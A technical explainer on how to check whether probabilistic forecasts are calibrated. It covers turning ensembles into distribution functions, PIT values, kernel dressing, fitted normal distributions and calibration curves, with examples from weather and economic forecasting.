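# Checking the calibration of probabilistic forecasts against observed frequencies

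## What does it mean for a forecast distribution to be calibrated?

A probabilistic forecast gives probabilities for all the values an unknown quantity might take, whereas an ordinary forecast gives a single best guess. For the temperature at noon tomorrow, the best guess might be 18 °C, while a probabilistic forecast might give a 10% chance of 14 °C or less, a 50% chance of 18 °C or less and a 90% chance of 22 °C or less, with probabilities for every value in between. Weather services issue probabilistic forecasts, as do central banks for inflation and growth, and financial firms for portfolio losses.

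A forecast distribution is calibrated if outcomes fall at or below each forecast quantile as often as its stated probability implies. Meteorologists often call such forecasts "reliable". To check calibration, one compares the probabilities stated in many past forecasts with the observed frequencies of the outcomes.

### Distribution functions, quantiles and ensembles

A probabilistic forecast of a number is usually written as a forecast distribution function, F(y), which gives the forecast probability that the outcome will be at or below y. In the example above, F(14) = 0.10, F(18) = 0.50 and F(22) = 0.90. As y increases, F(y) goes from 0 to 1 without ever decreasing.

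The p-quantile is the value at which F reaches the probability p, so the 0.9-quantile of the noon temperature is 22 °C and the 0.5-quantile, or median, is 18 °C. The probability p is the quantile's nominal level. Two quantiles define an interval. For example, the 0.1-quantile is 14 °C and the 0.9-quantile is 22 °C, so the forecast probability that the temperature falls between them is 80%.

Many forecasts start as a set of values instead of a smooth function. A weather model predicts the atmosphere's future from an estimate of its present state, and both the estimate and the model always contain errors. Forecasters therefore run the model many times, with slightly different starting conditions or random variations along the way. The resulting set of forecasts is an ensemble, and each run is a member. Suppose ten members give noon temperatures of 15, 16, 16, 17, 18, 18, 19, 19, 20 and 22 °C.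 Four of the ten are at or below 17 °C, so the ensemble implies a probability of roughly 40% for that event. Operational ensembles are larger. *AIFS ENS becomes operational* (Lang and Magnusson, 2025) describes a machine-learning ensemble run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) with 50 perturbed members and one control member.

Counting members in this way assumes that the members are independent draws from one probability distribution and that the real atmosphere is one more draw from that same distribution. Talagrand, Candille and Descamps (2007) state this assumption in *On Some Aspects of Validation of Probabilistic Prediction* and concede that it may be unrealistic. For instance, the ECMWF ensemble of the time started its members from pairs of equal and opposite perturbations, which are not independent. Testing an ensemble's calibration means testing this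 assumption.

### Stated probabilities and observed frequencies

For a yes-or-no event, calibration means that the event occurs as often as forecast. If forecasters give a 30% chance of frost on many days, frost should occur on 30% of those days. Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) gives the same definition for rain and extends it to intervals. In its example, a forecaster gives a 75% probability that the day's maximum temperature in Denver will lie between 63 and 67 °F. The interval changes from day to day, but if the forecaster is well calibrated, in the long run 75% of the intervals will contain the actual maximum.

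Forecast distributions are calibrated when their probabilities match observed frequencies at every quantile level. The 0.9-quantile, for example, might be 22 °C for a day in May and 6 °C for a day in January, but on each day the forecast probability of an outcome at or below it is 90%. Over 200 days, about 180 outcomes should therefore fall at or below their own day's 0.9-quantile. If only 150 do, the observed frequency is 75% instead of 90%, and the forecasts were not calibrated at that level. The same check applies to the median, the 0.1-quantile and every other quantile. In *Verification*, Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen (2017) call a forecast calibrated if nobody can tell the observation apart from a random draw from the forecast distribution.

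Talagrand and colleagues give a stricter definition. A system is reliable if, for every distribution F it issues, the outcomes on the occasions when it issued F are themselves distributed according to F. In practice, exactly the same forecast distribution seldom recurs. Meteorologists therefore mostly use a weaker criterion and assess reliability on average, over something like one season and one region, as Leutbecher explained in *Diagnosis of Ensemble Forecasting Systems* at a 2009 ECMWF seminar. He adds that requiring the same agreement within any sufficiently large subset of cases is much more demanding.

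### Why one outcome settles nothing

Suppose a forecast gave a 10% chance that the next day's noon temperature would be 14 °C or less, and the temperature was 12 °C. This doesn't show that the forecast was wrong. Events that a calibrated system gives a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, and if they never happened, the system would be badly calibrated. Talagrand and colleagues make the same point about rain. If the forecast probability is 40%, neither a wet day nor a dry one makes the forecast a success or a failure. People tend to count a forecast as a success when an event given an 80% probability occurs, but then they would have to count it as a failure when the event doesn't occur, even though the forecast gave that outcome a 20% probability.

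A single forecast can be judged in extreme cases. If an ensemble has an unusually small spread and the outcome lands inside it, the forecasters correctly predicted that the forecast would be unusually accurate. If the outcome lands far outside the range of forecast uncertainty, it is fair to call the forecast a failure. But one such case can't show whether the forecasts are calibrated, because calibration is about frequencies over many forecasts.

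A second obstacle is that nobody ever observes the correct distribution, even afterwards. An ordinary temperature forecast can be compared with the next day's measurement, but a probabilistic forecast predicts a distribution, and only one temperature occurs. Researchers disagree about whether a correct distribution exists at all. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, imagine that nature picks a true distribution each day and draws the outcome from it, though they grant that this distribution is hypothetical. Talagrand and colleagues think that the forecast probability describes only our uncertainty and has no objective existence. Dawid (1982) held that the question can be left alone, since counting how often events follow their forecasts requires no "true" probability of rain on a given day. On all three views, checking calibration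 requires collecting enough forecast-outcome pairs to compare a distribution of outcomes with the forecast distributions.

How many pairs this takes depends on the fault. Large errors show up quickly. If a forecaster gives an event a probability of one half every day and it fails to occur for a month, the forecasts are clearly unreliable, because thirty misses in a row would have a probability of about one in a billion if the forecasts were reliable and the days independent. Errors in small probabilities take much longer to detect. Talagrand and colleagues consider an event that happens four times a year at some place, and a 50-member ensemble that issues a ten-day forecast daily and whose smallest non-zero probability is 1 in 50. They crudely estimate that it would take at least five years for the event to occur four times after a forecast of that probability. With 200 members it would take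 at least twenty years, and by then the forecasting system will have changed. Pooling many locations shortens the wait but treats all the places alike.

### Sharpness, and why calibration is not enough

A forecaster can be calibrated without knowing anything specific about tomorrow's weather. For example, they could issue the long-run distribution of noon temperatures for the time of year every day, which meteorologists call a climatological forecast. If the climate is stable, outcomes will fall below each quantile as often as the forecast predicts. But this forecast is nearly useless for deciding whether to cover vegetables on a particular night, because it doesn't reflect current weather conditions.

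It lacks sharpness, meaning how concentrated the forecast distributions are. Gneiting and colleagues define calibration as a joint property of the forecasts and the outcomes, and sharpness as a property of the forecasts alone. Nobody can assess calibration until the outcomes are known, but one can measure sharpness on the day the forecast is issued. For an ensemble, the usual measure of sharpness is the spread, which is the standard deviation of the members. A smaller spread means a sharper forecast. The width of a central interval is another suitable measure.

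A simulation in their paper quantifies the difference. For each of 10,000 days, it draws a number μ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, then draws the outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. One forecaster knows μ each day and issues the exact distribution from which the outcome is drawn. Another ignores μ and always issues the long-run distribution of outcomes, which is normal with mean 0 and variance 2. Both are calibrated over all the days together, and both forecasters' central 90% intervals contain the outcome about 90% of the time. But the informed forecaster's interval is about 3.3 units wide, while the other's is about 4.7 because it must also allow for the variation in μ.

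Gneiting and colleagues derive from this their principle for judging probabilistic forecasts, which is to maximise the sharpness of the forecast distributions subject to calibration. Calibration comes first because any forecaster can sharpen a distribution by shrinking the stated uncertainty. Leutbecher points out that a single-valued forecast is infinitely sharp. A narrow distribution is therefore better only if it is also calibrated, and among calibrated forecasts the narrowest is the most informative.

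Gneiting and colleagues conjecture that pursuing sharpness subject to calibration leads to the best attainable forecast, which is the distribution that generates the outcome. A weaker version of the conjecture says that any sufficiently calibrated forecaster's distributions must be at least as spread out as the ideal forecaster's. They distinguish three forms of calibration and find that none is strong enough by itself to support even the weaker version. The form described here, which they call probabilistic calibration, is the most widely used of the three.

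*Evaluating Density Forecasts with Applications to Financial Risk Management* (Diebold, Gunther and Tay, 1998) gives a reason to aim for the correct distribution. It shows that no ranking of two incorrect forecasts can satisfy every user. Someone who needs only the mean may do better with a forecast that has the right centre but is far too wide, while someone whose decision depends on the average squared value may prefer one with the right width but the wrong centre. The correct distribution, however, is at least as good as any other forecast for every user, whatever losses they face.

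### Too narrow and too wide

Miscalibrated forecasts are called under-dispersed if their distributions are too narrow for the errors that occur. The forecaster is overconfident, and outcomes fall in the tails or beyond them too often. If 80% intervals contain only 60% of the outcomes, the forecasts are probably under-dispersed. Over-dispersed forecasts have distributions that are too wide, so their 80% intervals might contain 95% of the outcomes.

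Over-dispersion and under-dispersion describe a forecast's width relative to its errors. The climatological forecast is very wide but not over-dispersed, because its errors are as large as its width implies. A very sharp ensemble can be over-dispersed if the errors of its mean are smaller than its spread implies.

The same system can have both faults at different lead times. Leutbecher reports a comparison of three ten-member ensembles, from the Canadian, American and European weather centres, forecasting the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface (roughly the middle of the atmosphere) over the northern mid-latitudes in May and June 2002. All three were over-dispersed in the first days of the forecast and under-dispersed later on. The European centre (ECMWF) later removed its early excess of spread. A more active representation of physical processes in its model generated more spread, which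 let the centre cut the initial perturbations by 30%.

### Where the check came from

Weather forecasters in the United States were already giving probabilities of rain in the 1970s, and Dawid cites 1977 work by Murphy and Winkler that found experienced forecasters to be well calibrated on the whole. Dawid's 1982 paper proves that a forecaster who makes a new forecast each day, learns the outcome, and always obeys the laws of probability must be certain of being well calibrated in the long run. Even if 80% of past temperatures had been above the forecast medians, the theory would still require that certainty. Dawid saw this as a problem for the theory. A forecaster's own confidence is therefore no substitute for comparing the forecasts with outcomes.

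Dawid (1984), in *Present Position and Potential Developments*, set out the prequential approach (from "probability" and "sequential"). Its central principle, as Dawid and Vovk restated it in *Prequential probability* (1999), is that any criterion for judging a forecaster should depend only on the forecasts issued and the outcomes that followed. The method behind the forecasts is irrelevant, and so are the forecasts that the forecaster would have made had events gone differently. The same check therefore applies to a physical model, a statistical formula, a neural network or a person's judgment. Dawid also proposed the probability integral transform (PIT) value, on which most modern checks rely. It is the forecast distribution function evaluated at the actual outcome.

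Economists adopted the check later. Diebold and colleagues observed that economists had mostly evaluated single-valued forecasts and paid little attention to full distributions. They gave three reasons: building such forecasts used to require dubious assumptions, few users had wanted them, and evaluating them looked hard because the true distribution is never observed. Computers had dealt with the first problem, and the growth of financial risk management had dealt with the second. They addressed the third with the PIT, which they traced back at least to Rosenblatt in 1952, and applied it to forecasts of daily returns on the S&P 500.

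Meteorologists had meanwhile developed a version suited to ensembles. ECMWF and the American National Centers for Environmental Prediction had both been running ensembles operationally since 1992 and needed a way to tell whether the spread was right. Anderson (1996), in *A method of producing and evaluating probabilistic forecasts from ensemble model integrations*, used the ensemble members to divide the range of possible values into bins, each equally likely to contain the truth if the ensemble is sound, and then tested whether the observations were consistent with those equal probabilities. Applied to a climate model driven by observed sea surface temperatures, the method showed too little variability in the upper atmosphere. Anderson noted that the British, European and American centres were already using the technique under the name "Talagrand diagrams", after the first author of the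 2007 paper on validation. He also warned that it tests only consistency and that a complete assessment needs other tools.

Forecasters still run these checks routinely. Lang and Magnusson reported in autumn 2025 that ECMWF's new machine-learning ensemble was over-dispersed for a range of upper-air variables. They suspected the cause was the starting perturbations, which the ensemble had inherited from the older physics-based system even though its own errors were smaller. Haiden's *Medium-range forecast skill of 2m temperature in the IFS and AIFS*, from an ECMWF meeting in June 2026, covered both forecast error and the reliability of the spread.

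In *Forecasting Macroeconomic Risks in the UK*, Aikman, Bidder and colleagues (2025), a group that includes Bank of England staff, examined the Bank's fan charts, which draw the forecast distribution of inflation or growth as widening bands. They found the inflation charts fairly well calibrated and the growth charts less so. They also built a rival statistical model. For inflation one month ahead, the model's band from the 0.1-quantile to the 0.9-quantile almost always contained the outcome. They present this as a sign of close agreement, but a calibrated band should miss about one outcome in five. Their inflation model passed a formal test of calibration across all forecast horizons together, so if the one-month band is too wide, the joint test did not detect this.

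## How does an ensemble become a distribution function?

An ensemble gives a few dozen numbers, but checking calibration requires a probability for every value the outcome might take. The simplest method is to count members, but this gives slightly wrong probabilities even if the ensemble is perfect. Forecasters can smooth the counts in several ways, and the results differ most for values that no member reached.

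### A distribution for one occasion

The forecast distribution function F(y) is conditional on what forecasters knew when they issued the forecast, so Monday's and Wednesday's forecasts of Thursday's noon temperature are different functions. Both can be calibrated, although Wednesday's will usually be sharper. Spaeth and Roberts (2026), in *Ensemble size effects on conditional reliability estimates*, treat ensemble members as independent draws from a distribution specific to each forecast case. An infinitely large ensemble would reveal that distribution exactly, but a finite one gives only an estimate.

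A climatological distribution uses only past observations. In the lecture slides *Constructing Probability Forecasts*, Tippett (2010) fits a normal distribution to the mean June-to-August temperature in Trieste over the thirty summers from 1980 to 2009. The mean is 23.7 °C and the standard deviation 1.1 °C, which gives an 88% chance of a summer below 25 °C and a one-in-three chance of a summer above 24.2 °C. In Tippett's illustrations, a modestly skilful forecast for a particular summer raises the chance of exceeding 24.2 °C to 48.7%, and a highly skilful one raises it to 73.1%.

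Even a climatological distribution depends on which past observations are included. Nipen and Stull (2011), in *Calibrating probabilistic forecasts from an NWP ensemble*, compute it as the fraction of past observations below each threshold. Using all days of the year gives a very broad distribution, and using only days from the same season gives a narrower one. Neither distribution takes the current state of the atmosphere into account.

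Each F also describes one quantity at one time. Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues prove in *Foundation Model Forecasts* (2025) that separate distributions for successive days cannot determine the probability of an event that depends on all of those days. For example, five daily distributions of a portfolio's returns don't give the chance of losing more than 5% over the week, because losses might cluster or be offset by gains. Ensemble members contain this information if each is a complete simulated path, but converting them into a separate F for each day discards it.

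### Counting members

For an ensemble of M members, the basic conversion is

F(y) = (number of members at or below y) / M

Suppose the ten noon temperatures in the previous section, given there in whole degrees, are 15.1, 15.8, 16.3, 17.2, 17.7, 18.1, 18.8, 19.4, 20.2 and 22.0 °C to one decimal place. F is 0 below 15.1 °C and rises by 0.1 at each member. Five members are at or below 18 °C, so F(18) = 0.5. F stays at 0.9 from 20.2 °C until it reaches 1 at 22.0 °C. This step function is the empirical distribution function of the ensemble.

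This function assigns zero probability to temperatures above 22.0 °C, which ten simulations are too few to justify. Tippett gives an example from seasonal forecasting, where the event was a temperature above the 85th percentile. For 1972 no member exceeded the threshold, so the forecast probability was zero, but the event happened. Replacing the count with a fitted normal distribution gave 1972 a small but non-zero probability. It also raised the Brier skill score from 0.46 to 0.52. This score compares forecasts of yes-or-no events with climatology and equals 1 for perfect forecasts. With fewer than fifty seasons in the record, 1972 alone could account for much of the gain.

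### Why a perfect ensemble still misstates the odds

Suppose that the ensemble is perfect, in the sense that the outcome and the ten members are exchangeable. This means that swapping any of the eleven values would leave their joint probabilities unchanged, which holds if all eleven are independent draws from the same distribution. Put the eleven values in order and assume for now that no two are equal. The outcome is then equally likely to occupy each of the eleven positions. It lies at or below the k-th smallest member exactly when it occupies one of the first k positions, so

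P(outcome ≤ k-th smallest member) = k/(M + 1)

The step function gives k/M instead. With ten members the two compare as follows:

| Member | Step function, k/10 | Actual frequency, k/11 | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 10% | 9.1% | −0.9 points |
| 5th | 50% | 45.5% | −4.5 points |
| 9th | 90% | 81.8% | −8.2 points |
| Largest | 100% | 90.9% | −9.1 points |

The outcome exceeds all ten members in one case in eleven, although F gives that event zero probability. It also falls below all ten in one case in eleven, so it lands outside the ensemble's range 18% of the time. A forecaster who treated the range as a 100% interval would wrongly conclude that the ensemble was under-dispersed. With M members, the chance of an outcome outside the range is 2/(M + 1), or about 4% for 50 members. *On the Design and use of Ensembles of Multi-model Simulations for Forecasting* (2016) approximates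 this as 2/N for N members.

In *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting Using Ensemble Model Output Statistics and Minimum CRPS Estimation*, Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues (2005) use the same result to interpret a five-member ensemble run at the University of Washington. They treat the range from its lowest to its highest member as a 66⅔% interval, because a sixth outcome should fall inside it four times in six.

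The k/(M + 1) rule holds on average over many ensembles. For any one ensemble, the true chance of exceeding the largest member may be quite different. With ten members, for example, that chance is above 20% whenever all ten fall in the lowest 80% of the true distribution, which happens with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. The ten values alone are not enough to tell whether this has happened.

Exchangeability can also fail when the ensemble includes a control run, which starts from the forecasters' best estimate of the atmosphere without the perturbations that the other members receive. It can fail, too, because observations contain measurement error and the members don't. Anderson and others suggested adding random noise to the members to match this error before ranking the observation among them. Gneiting and colleagues tried this on the Washington ensemble, and their rank histograms looked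 almost identical with and without the noise.

The correction for finite size is to set F at the k-th smallest member to k/(M + 1) and join the points with straight lines. Writing xₖ for that member, for y between xₖ and xₖ₊₁ this gives

F(y) = [k + (y − xₖ)/(xₖ₊₁ − xₖ)] / (M + 1)

In the example, 19 °C lies a third of the way from the seventh member to the eighth, so F(19) = 7⅓/11 = 0.667, whereas the step function gives 0.7. Nipen and Stull call this construction the binned probability ensemble, after Anderson's equally likely bins. Straight lines spread the probability evenly within each gap, so the density is high where members are close together.

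A probability of 1/(M + 1) remains beyond each end of the ensemble, and the members give no direct information about how far out that probability should extend. Nipen and Stull let the forecaster choose a function for the shape of each tail. For rainfall, they cite a scheme by Hamill and Colucci that uses a straight line below the lowest member and a Gumbel distribution, which statisticians use for extremes, above the highest. Flowerdew (2014), in *Calibrating ensemble reliability whilst preserving spatial structure*, ends his distributions at fixed outer bounds for each variable and suggests an extreme-value distribution as a more elaborate alternative.

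### Kernel dressing

Kernel dressing replaces each member with a smooth bump and averages the bumps. With normal bumps, and Φ for the standard normal distribution function, the result is

F(y) = (1/M) Σᵢ Φ((y − a·xᵢ − ω)/σ)

Here σ is the width of each bump, ω shifts the whole ensemble, and a stretches or shrinks it. In the simplest version a = 1 and ω = 0, so each bump sits on its own member. Unlike a single fitted curve, the sum can have several peaks. If half the members predict that a cold front will arrive before noon and the other half predict that it won't, the dressed ensemble keeps both possibilities.

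Bröcker and Smith (2008), in *From ensemble forecasts to predictive distribution functions*, show that the mean of this distribution is ω + a·m and its variance is σ² + a²·v, where m and v are the mean and variance of the members. With a = 1, the dressed distribution is always wider than the raw ensemble, which helps if the ensemble is under-dispersed but hurts if it is over-dispersed. Their remedy, affine kernel dressing, also adjusts a, so that the ensemble can shrink before the kernels widen it.

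Bröcker and Smith fit a, ω and σ to past forecasts and outcomes by minimising the ignorance score, which is minus the logarithm of the forecast density at the outcome. They treat an ensemble as a source of information, which the forecaster must learn from experience to translate into a distribution. They reject the idea that the members must be draws from the same distribution as the outcome, since they think few if any real ensembles meet that condition.

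A related method, Bayesian model averaging, gives the members unequal weights. In *Using Bayesian Model Averaging to Calibrate Forecast Ensembles* (2005), Raftery, Gneiting and colleagues correct each member for its own bias, put a distribution around it and take a weighted average of these distributions. This makes sense if the members come from different models, some better than others. Bröcker and Smith consider it needlessly complex for interchangeable members from one model.

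Beyond the outermost member, the dressed forecast depends almost entirely on one bump, and a normal bump dies away fast. An outcome several widths outside the ensemble then receives almost no probability, although such outcomes occur. Bröcker and Smith therefore mix in climatology:

F(y) = α·F_dressed(y) + (1 − α)·F_climatology(y)

They fit the weight α along with the other parameters. For ten-day temperature forecasts at Heligoland, an island in the North Sea, using ECMWF's 51 members, climatology received a weight of about 5%. The forecast density at the outcome is therefore always at least about 5% of the climatological density, which protects the forecaster unless the outcome is outside the historical range.

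### Fitting a distribution

Instead of building on every member, the forecaster can choose a family of distributions and let the ensemble set its parameters. The standard example is nonhomogeneous Gaussian regression, which Gneiting and colleagues introduced under the name ensemble model output statistics (EMOS). "Nonhomogeneous" means that the variance changes from one forecast to the next. The forecast is a normal distribution with

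mean = a + b₁x₁ + … + b_M x_M

variance = c + d·S²

where S² is the variance of the members. If the members are interchangeable, one coefficient on the ensemble mean can replace the separate ones. The constant a corrects a steady bias. The coefficients c and d, neither of them negative, determine how the spread translates into uncertainty. If large spread doesn't go with large errors, d will be close to zero and every forecast will have nearly the same width.

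Gneiting and colleagues estimate the coefficients from recent forecasts by minimising the average CRPS. For a single forecast, the CRPS is the squared difference between F and a function that steps from 0 to 1 at the outcome, integrated over all values. They compared this method with maximum likelihood, the conventional one, on 48-hour temperature forecasts for the North American Pacific Northwest in spring 2000, changing only the fitting criterion and keeping the formula and data the same. With maximum likelihood, the 66⅔% intervals contained 72.7% of the outcomes and were 5.9 degrees wide on average. With minimum CRPS, they contained 68.6% and were 5.4 degrees wide.

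The fitted distribution can differ a great deal from the ensemble. For a sea level pressure forecast at Hope Airport in British Columbia, the five Washington members ranged from 1003.7 to 1016.8 millibars, but the fitted 66⅔% interval ran only from 1007.3 to 1011.9. The fitted interval was narrower than the ensemble range in about 28% of the pressure forecasts, even though ensembles are typically too narrow.

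This approach assumes that the past relation between ensemble and error still holds and that the normal shape is right. If the members form two clusters, a single normal distribution puts its highest density between them, where there may be no members. Its mean and variance also determine its tails, whatever the real tails look like. The fitted intervals can therefore be miscalibrated for a skewed variable or one with many extreme values.

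The ten temperatures show how much the choice of construction matters. In the table, the bumps have σ = 1 °C, the normal distribution simply takes the ensemble's own mean and variance (with M − 1 in the denominator), and the interpolated version runs in a straight line from the top member to an upper bound of 40 °C:

| Construction | At or below 18 °C | Above 22 °C | Above 25 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
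| Step function | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| k/(M + 1) with straight lines | 52% | 9.1% | 7.6% |
| Kernel dressing | 51% | 5.4% | 0.01% |
| Normal distribution | 49% | 3.1% | 0.05% |

The four versions agree on the middle of the distribution to within about three percentage points. At 25 °C, three degrees above the warmest member, the interpolated and dressed versions differ by a factor of more than 500. Neither extreme is credible, because the interpolated version's straight line makes 39 °C as likely as 23 °C, and the dressed version's narrow bumps make 25 °C almost impossible.

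The normal distribution is also overconfident, because its mean and variance are estimated from ten values but used as if they were exact. Bröcker and Smith mention that a Student t-distribution, which has heavier tails, should replace it in this case. For these ten members, the t-distribution gives 5.5% above 22 °C and 0.6% above 25 °C.

### Starting from forecast quantiles

Some forecasting systems issue quantiles directly and never produce members. Straight lines or a smooth rising curve can join them. If a forecast gives the value q₁ at level p₁ and the next value q₂ at level p₂, the straight-line version between them is

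F(y) = p₁ + (p₂ − p₁)·(y − q₁)/(q₂ − q₁)

The forecast from the previous section has a median of 18 °C and a 0.9-quantile of 22 °C. Interpolation gives F(20) = 0.7, but the quantiles alone imply only that F(20) lies between 0.5 and 0.9. Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, compute an upper and a lower version of F from the quantiles and test whether the outcomes are compatible with the two together. The test therefore needs no assumption about the shape of F between the quantiles. For equally spaced levels, the gap between the upper and lower PIT values equals the spacing, so nine quantiles from 0.1 to 0.9 leave a gap of 0.1.

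The tails are again poorly constrained. The same forecast puts 10% of its probability above 22 °C, so the chance of a temperature above 25 °C could be anything from 0 to 10%. A normal distribution through the two quantiles would make it 1.2%. Perez-Diaz and colleagues warn that a model trained on levels from 0.1 to 0.9 cannot give reliable 1st or 99th percentiles without retraining. Software can still produce them. The reichlab package *distfromq* rebuilds a distribution from its quantiles by interpolating between the given values and approximating the tails with an assumed family of distributions. A calibration check at the 99% level would then test that assumed family.

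### Ties and zero rainfall

The k/(M + 1) result assumed that no two values were equal, but rounding often produces ties. To the nearest degree, the ten temperatures become 15, 16, 16, 17, 18, 18, 19, 19, 20 and 22 °C. If the thermometer also reads 18 °C, four members are below the outcome and two equal it, so the outcome could be fifth, sixth or seventh in order. Choosing one of these three positions at random, with equal probability, solves the problem because the three tied values are exchangeable. Always choosing the lowest would make outcomes look colder than the forecasts.

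Rainfall has a more serious version of the problem, because many days have exactly zero rain. A forecast distribution for rainfall should therefore give the value zero a positive probability, called a point mass. If the forecast probability of a dry day is 60%, F jumps from 0 to 0.6 at zero. A normal distribution can't represent this jump, and it also gives some probability to negative rainfall. Flowerdew points out that no direct transformation can turn such a variable into a normal one. His method works with probabilities at fixed thresholds and sets every value below the lowest threshold to zero. For forecasts that consist of quantiles, the R function *spline_cdf* treats repeated values as a point mass and fits a smooth curve to the rest.

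The jump also affects the PIT value, which is F evaluated at the outcome. In the rainfall example every dry day would give exactly 0.6, and no day could give anything lower, so even perfect forecasts would seem to fail the check. The usual remedy, which Arnold and colleagues build into their definition, is a randomised PIT value:

u = F(y−) + V·[F(y) − F(y−)]

where F(y−) is the forecast probability of an outcome strictly below y, and V is a random number spread evenly between 0 and 1. A dry day now receives a random value between 0 and 0.6. If 60% of such days are in fact dry, these values fill that part of the scale evenly, as they should. Where F has no jump, the formula reduces to F(y).

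Randomisation also removes the finite-size error from a raw ensemble. If r is the outcome's position among all M + 1 values, with ties broken at random, then (r − 1 + V)/(M + 1) is evenly distributed between 0 and 1 for any exchangeable ensemble, however small. For example, if six of ten members are dry and the day is dry, the outcome ties with those six members, so r is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 7. Repeating the calculation gives slightly different results, but this matters little when there are many cases.

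### Testing the ensemble or the fitted layer

Ranking outcomes among the members tests the ensemble itself, but anyone who first dresses the members or fits a curve to them is also testing that added layer. In Nipen and Stull's scheme, an uncertainty model converts the ensemble into a distribution, and a separate step then relabels its probabilities according to where past outcomes fell. A flat result after the second step shows that the relabelling worked, but the original ensemble may still have been biased or too narrow. A poor result from a normal distribution fitted to raw members could come from a bad ensemble or from a variable that isn't normal.

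A raw ensemble and a fitted distribution need to be in the same form before they can be compared. Gneiting and colleagues describe two ways to do this, either fitting a distribution to the raw ensemble or turning the fitted distribution into an m-member ensemble by taking its quantiles at levels 1/(m + 1), 2/(m + 1), ..., m/(m + 1). The second way adds no assumption about the shape of the raw ensemble's distribution. It also gives both forecasts the same number of members, which matters because small ensembles flatten reliability diagrams and increase summary measures such as the relative L2 calibration error.

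In *Post-processing probabilities of exceeding historical heat records*, Wang, Zhang and Hou (2026) show that fitting a distribution to an ensemble can turn underforecasting of record heat into overforecasting. They compared forecasts of daily maximum temperature over land, one to seven days ahead, for most of 2022 with ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather. They evaluated two ensembles before and after refitting each with a normal distribution, trained on a rolling window of 60 earlier daily forecasts. They defined a record as a temperature above the local maximum for that calendar month in 1979–2017. For WeatherNext 2, a machine-learning ensemble from Google, the fit improved the average CRPS from 0.964 to 0.687 K. But the raw ensemble forecast record heat only 0.37 times as often as it occurred, and the fitted version forecast it 1.97 times as often.

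The result was even clearer for ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. With probabilities calculated by counting members, it forecast records 1.09 times as often as they occurred, and the uncertainty range included the correct value of 1. The fit improved its CRPS from 1.023 to 0.815 K, but the fitted version forecast records 2.81 times as often as they occurred. A forecaster who checked only the fitted version would have blamed the ensemble for the excess record heat that the fit introduced.

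## How is the forecast distribution compared with what happened?

Each forecast case supplies a distribution function F and one outcome y. The standard method first replaces each outcome with its PIT value, F(y), which is the probability that the forecast gave to outcomes at or below y. In the interpolated forecast from the previous section, for example, an outcome of 20 °C has a PIT value of 0.7. PIT values all lie on the same scale from 0 to 1, so they can be pooled across cases. Pooling the raw outcomes would be misleading, because 10 °C might be far above the forecast in January and far below it in May.

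### The calibration curve

The rest of the procedure is counting:

1. Evaluate each forecast distribution function at its own outcome to get the PIT value.
2. Choose some nominal levels p. For each one, count the PIT values at or below p and divide by the number of cases. This gives the observed frequency.
3. Plot the observed frequency (vertical axis) against p (horizontal axis). This is the calibration curve, and perfect calibration is the 1:1 line.
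4. Subtract p from each observed frequency and plot these residuals against p.

Suppose ten forecasts have the PIT values 0.03, 0.08, 0.12, 0.31, 0.44, 0.62, 0.85, 0.91, 0.96 and 0.98, listed here in order of size. At five levels the counts are:

| Nominal level p | PIT values at or below p | Observed frequency | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.2 | +0.10 |
| 0.25 | 3 | 0.3 | +0.05 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.5 | 0 |
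| 0.75 | 6 | 0.6 | −0.15 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 0.7 | −0.20 |

Two of the ten outcomes fell at or below their 0.1-quantiles and seven fell at or below their 0.9-quantiles, where we would expect one and nine. Ten cases are too few to conclude much from this, and a later section explains how many are enough.

The five levels also miss part of the curve, which rises by 0.1 at each of the ten PIT values and is flat in between. Just below level 0.85 the curve is still at 0.6, so the residual there is almost −0.25, larger in magnitude than any in the table. At level 0.12 the residual is +0.18. The largest gap anywhere on the curve is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test statistic. That test is one of several tests of PIT values in *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026). *Towards Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Events of Interest via Outcome-Conditional Recalibration* (2026) uses ten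 levels from 0.1 to 1, but level 1 gives no information about calibration because no PIT value exceeds 1 and the residual there is always zero.

### Why correct forecasts follow the 1:1 line

Take a single case, and suppose that F is continuous and is the correct distribution of the outcome Y. For any level p between 0 and 1, let q be the largest value at which F(q) = p. Such a value exists because a continuous F passes through every probability between 0 and 1. Since F never decreases, F(Y) ≤ p exactly when Y ≤ q. Therefore

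P(F(Y) ≤ p) = P(Y ≤ q) = F(q) = p

The last two steps use the assumption that F is correct and the definition of q. The PIT value is therefore uniformly distributed, meaning it is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

The proof does not depend on the shape of F. A narrow forecast for one day and a wide, skewed forecast for another both give uniform PIT values if they are correct, so these values can be pooled. Each of N correct forecasts has probability p of producing a PIT value at or below p, so the expected observed frequency is p at every level. This holds even if the cases depend on one another. Dependence only changes how far the curve is likely to stray from the line by chance.

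PIT values can be uniform even if the forecasts are not the best available, as with the climatological forecaster in the first section.

The proof also fails if F has jumps, as it does for rainfall. The randomised PIT value from the previous section solves this problem. The Python library `scores` avoids the random draw by spreading each case evenly over the range from F(y−) to F(y). Its tutorial, *The Probability Integral Transform (PIT)*, simulates 10,000 outcomes, sets the negative ones to zero and checks forecasts whose distribution is exactly right. If the software ignores the jump at zero, about 19% of the PIT values fall in the top tenth of the scale, and the forecasts appear to be biased low. If it accounts for the jump, the PIT values are evenly spread.

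### Why plot the residuals?

The residual plot contains the same information as the calibration curve but makes small errors easier to see. If both plots are 10 cm tall, a residual of 0.02 is 2 mm high on the calibration curve, whose vertical axis must run from 0 to 1, and 2 cm high on a residual plot that runs from −0.05 to +0.05. The calibration curve also tends to look better than it is, because the shortest distance from a point to the 1:1 line is about 30% less than the vertical distance, which measures the error.

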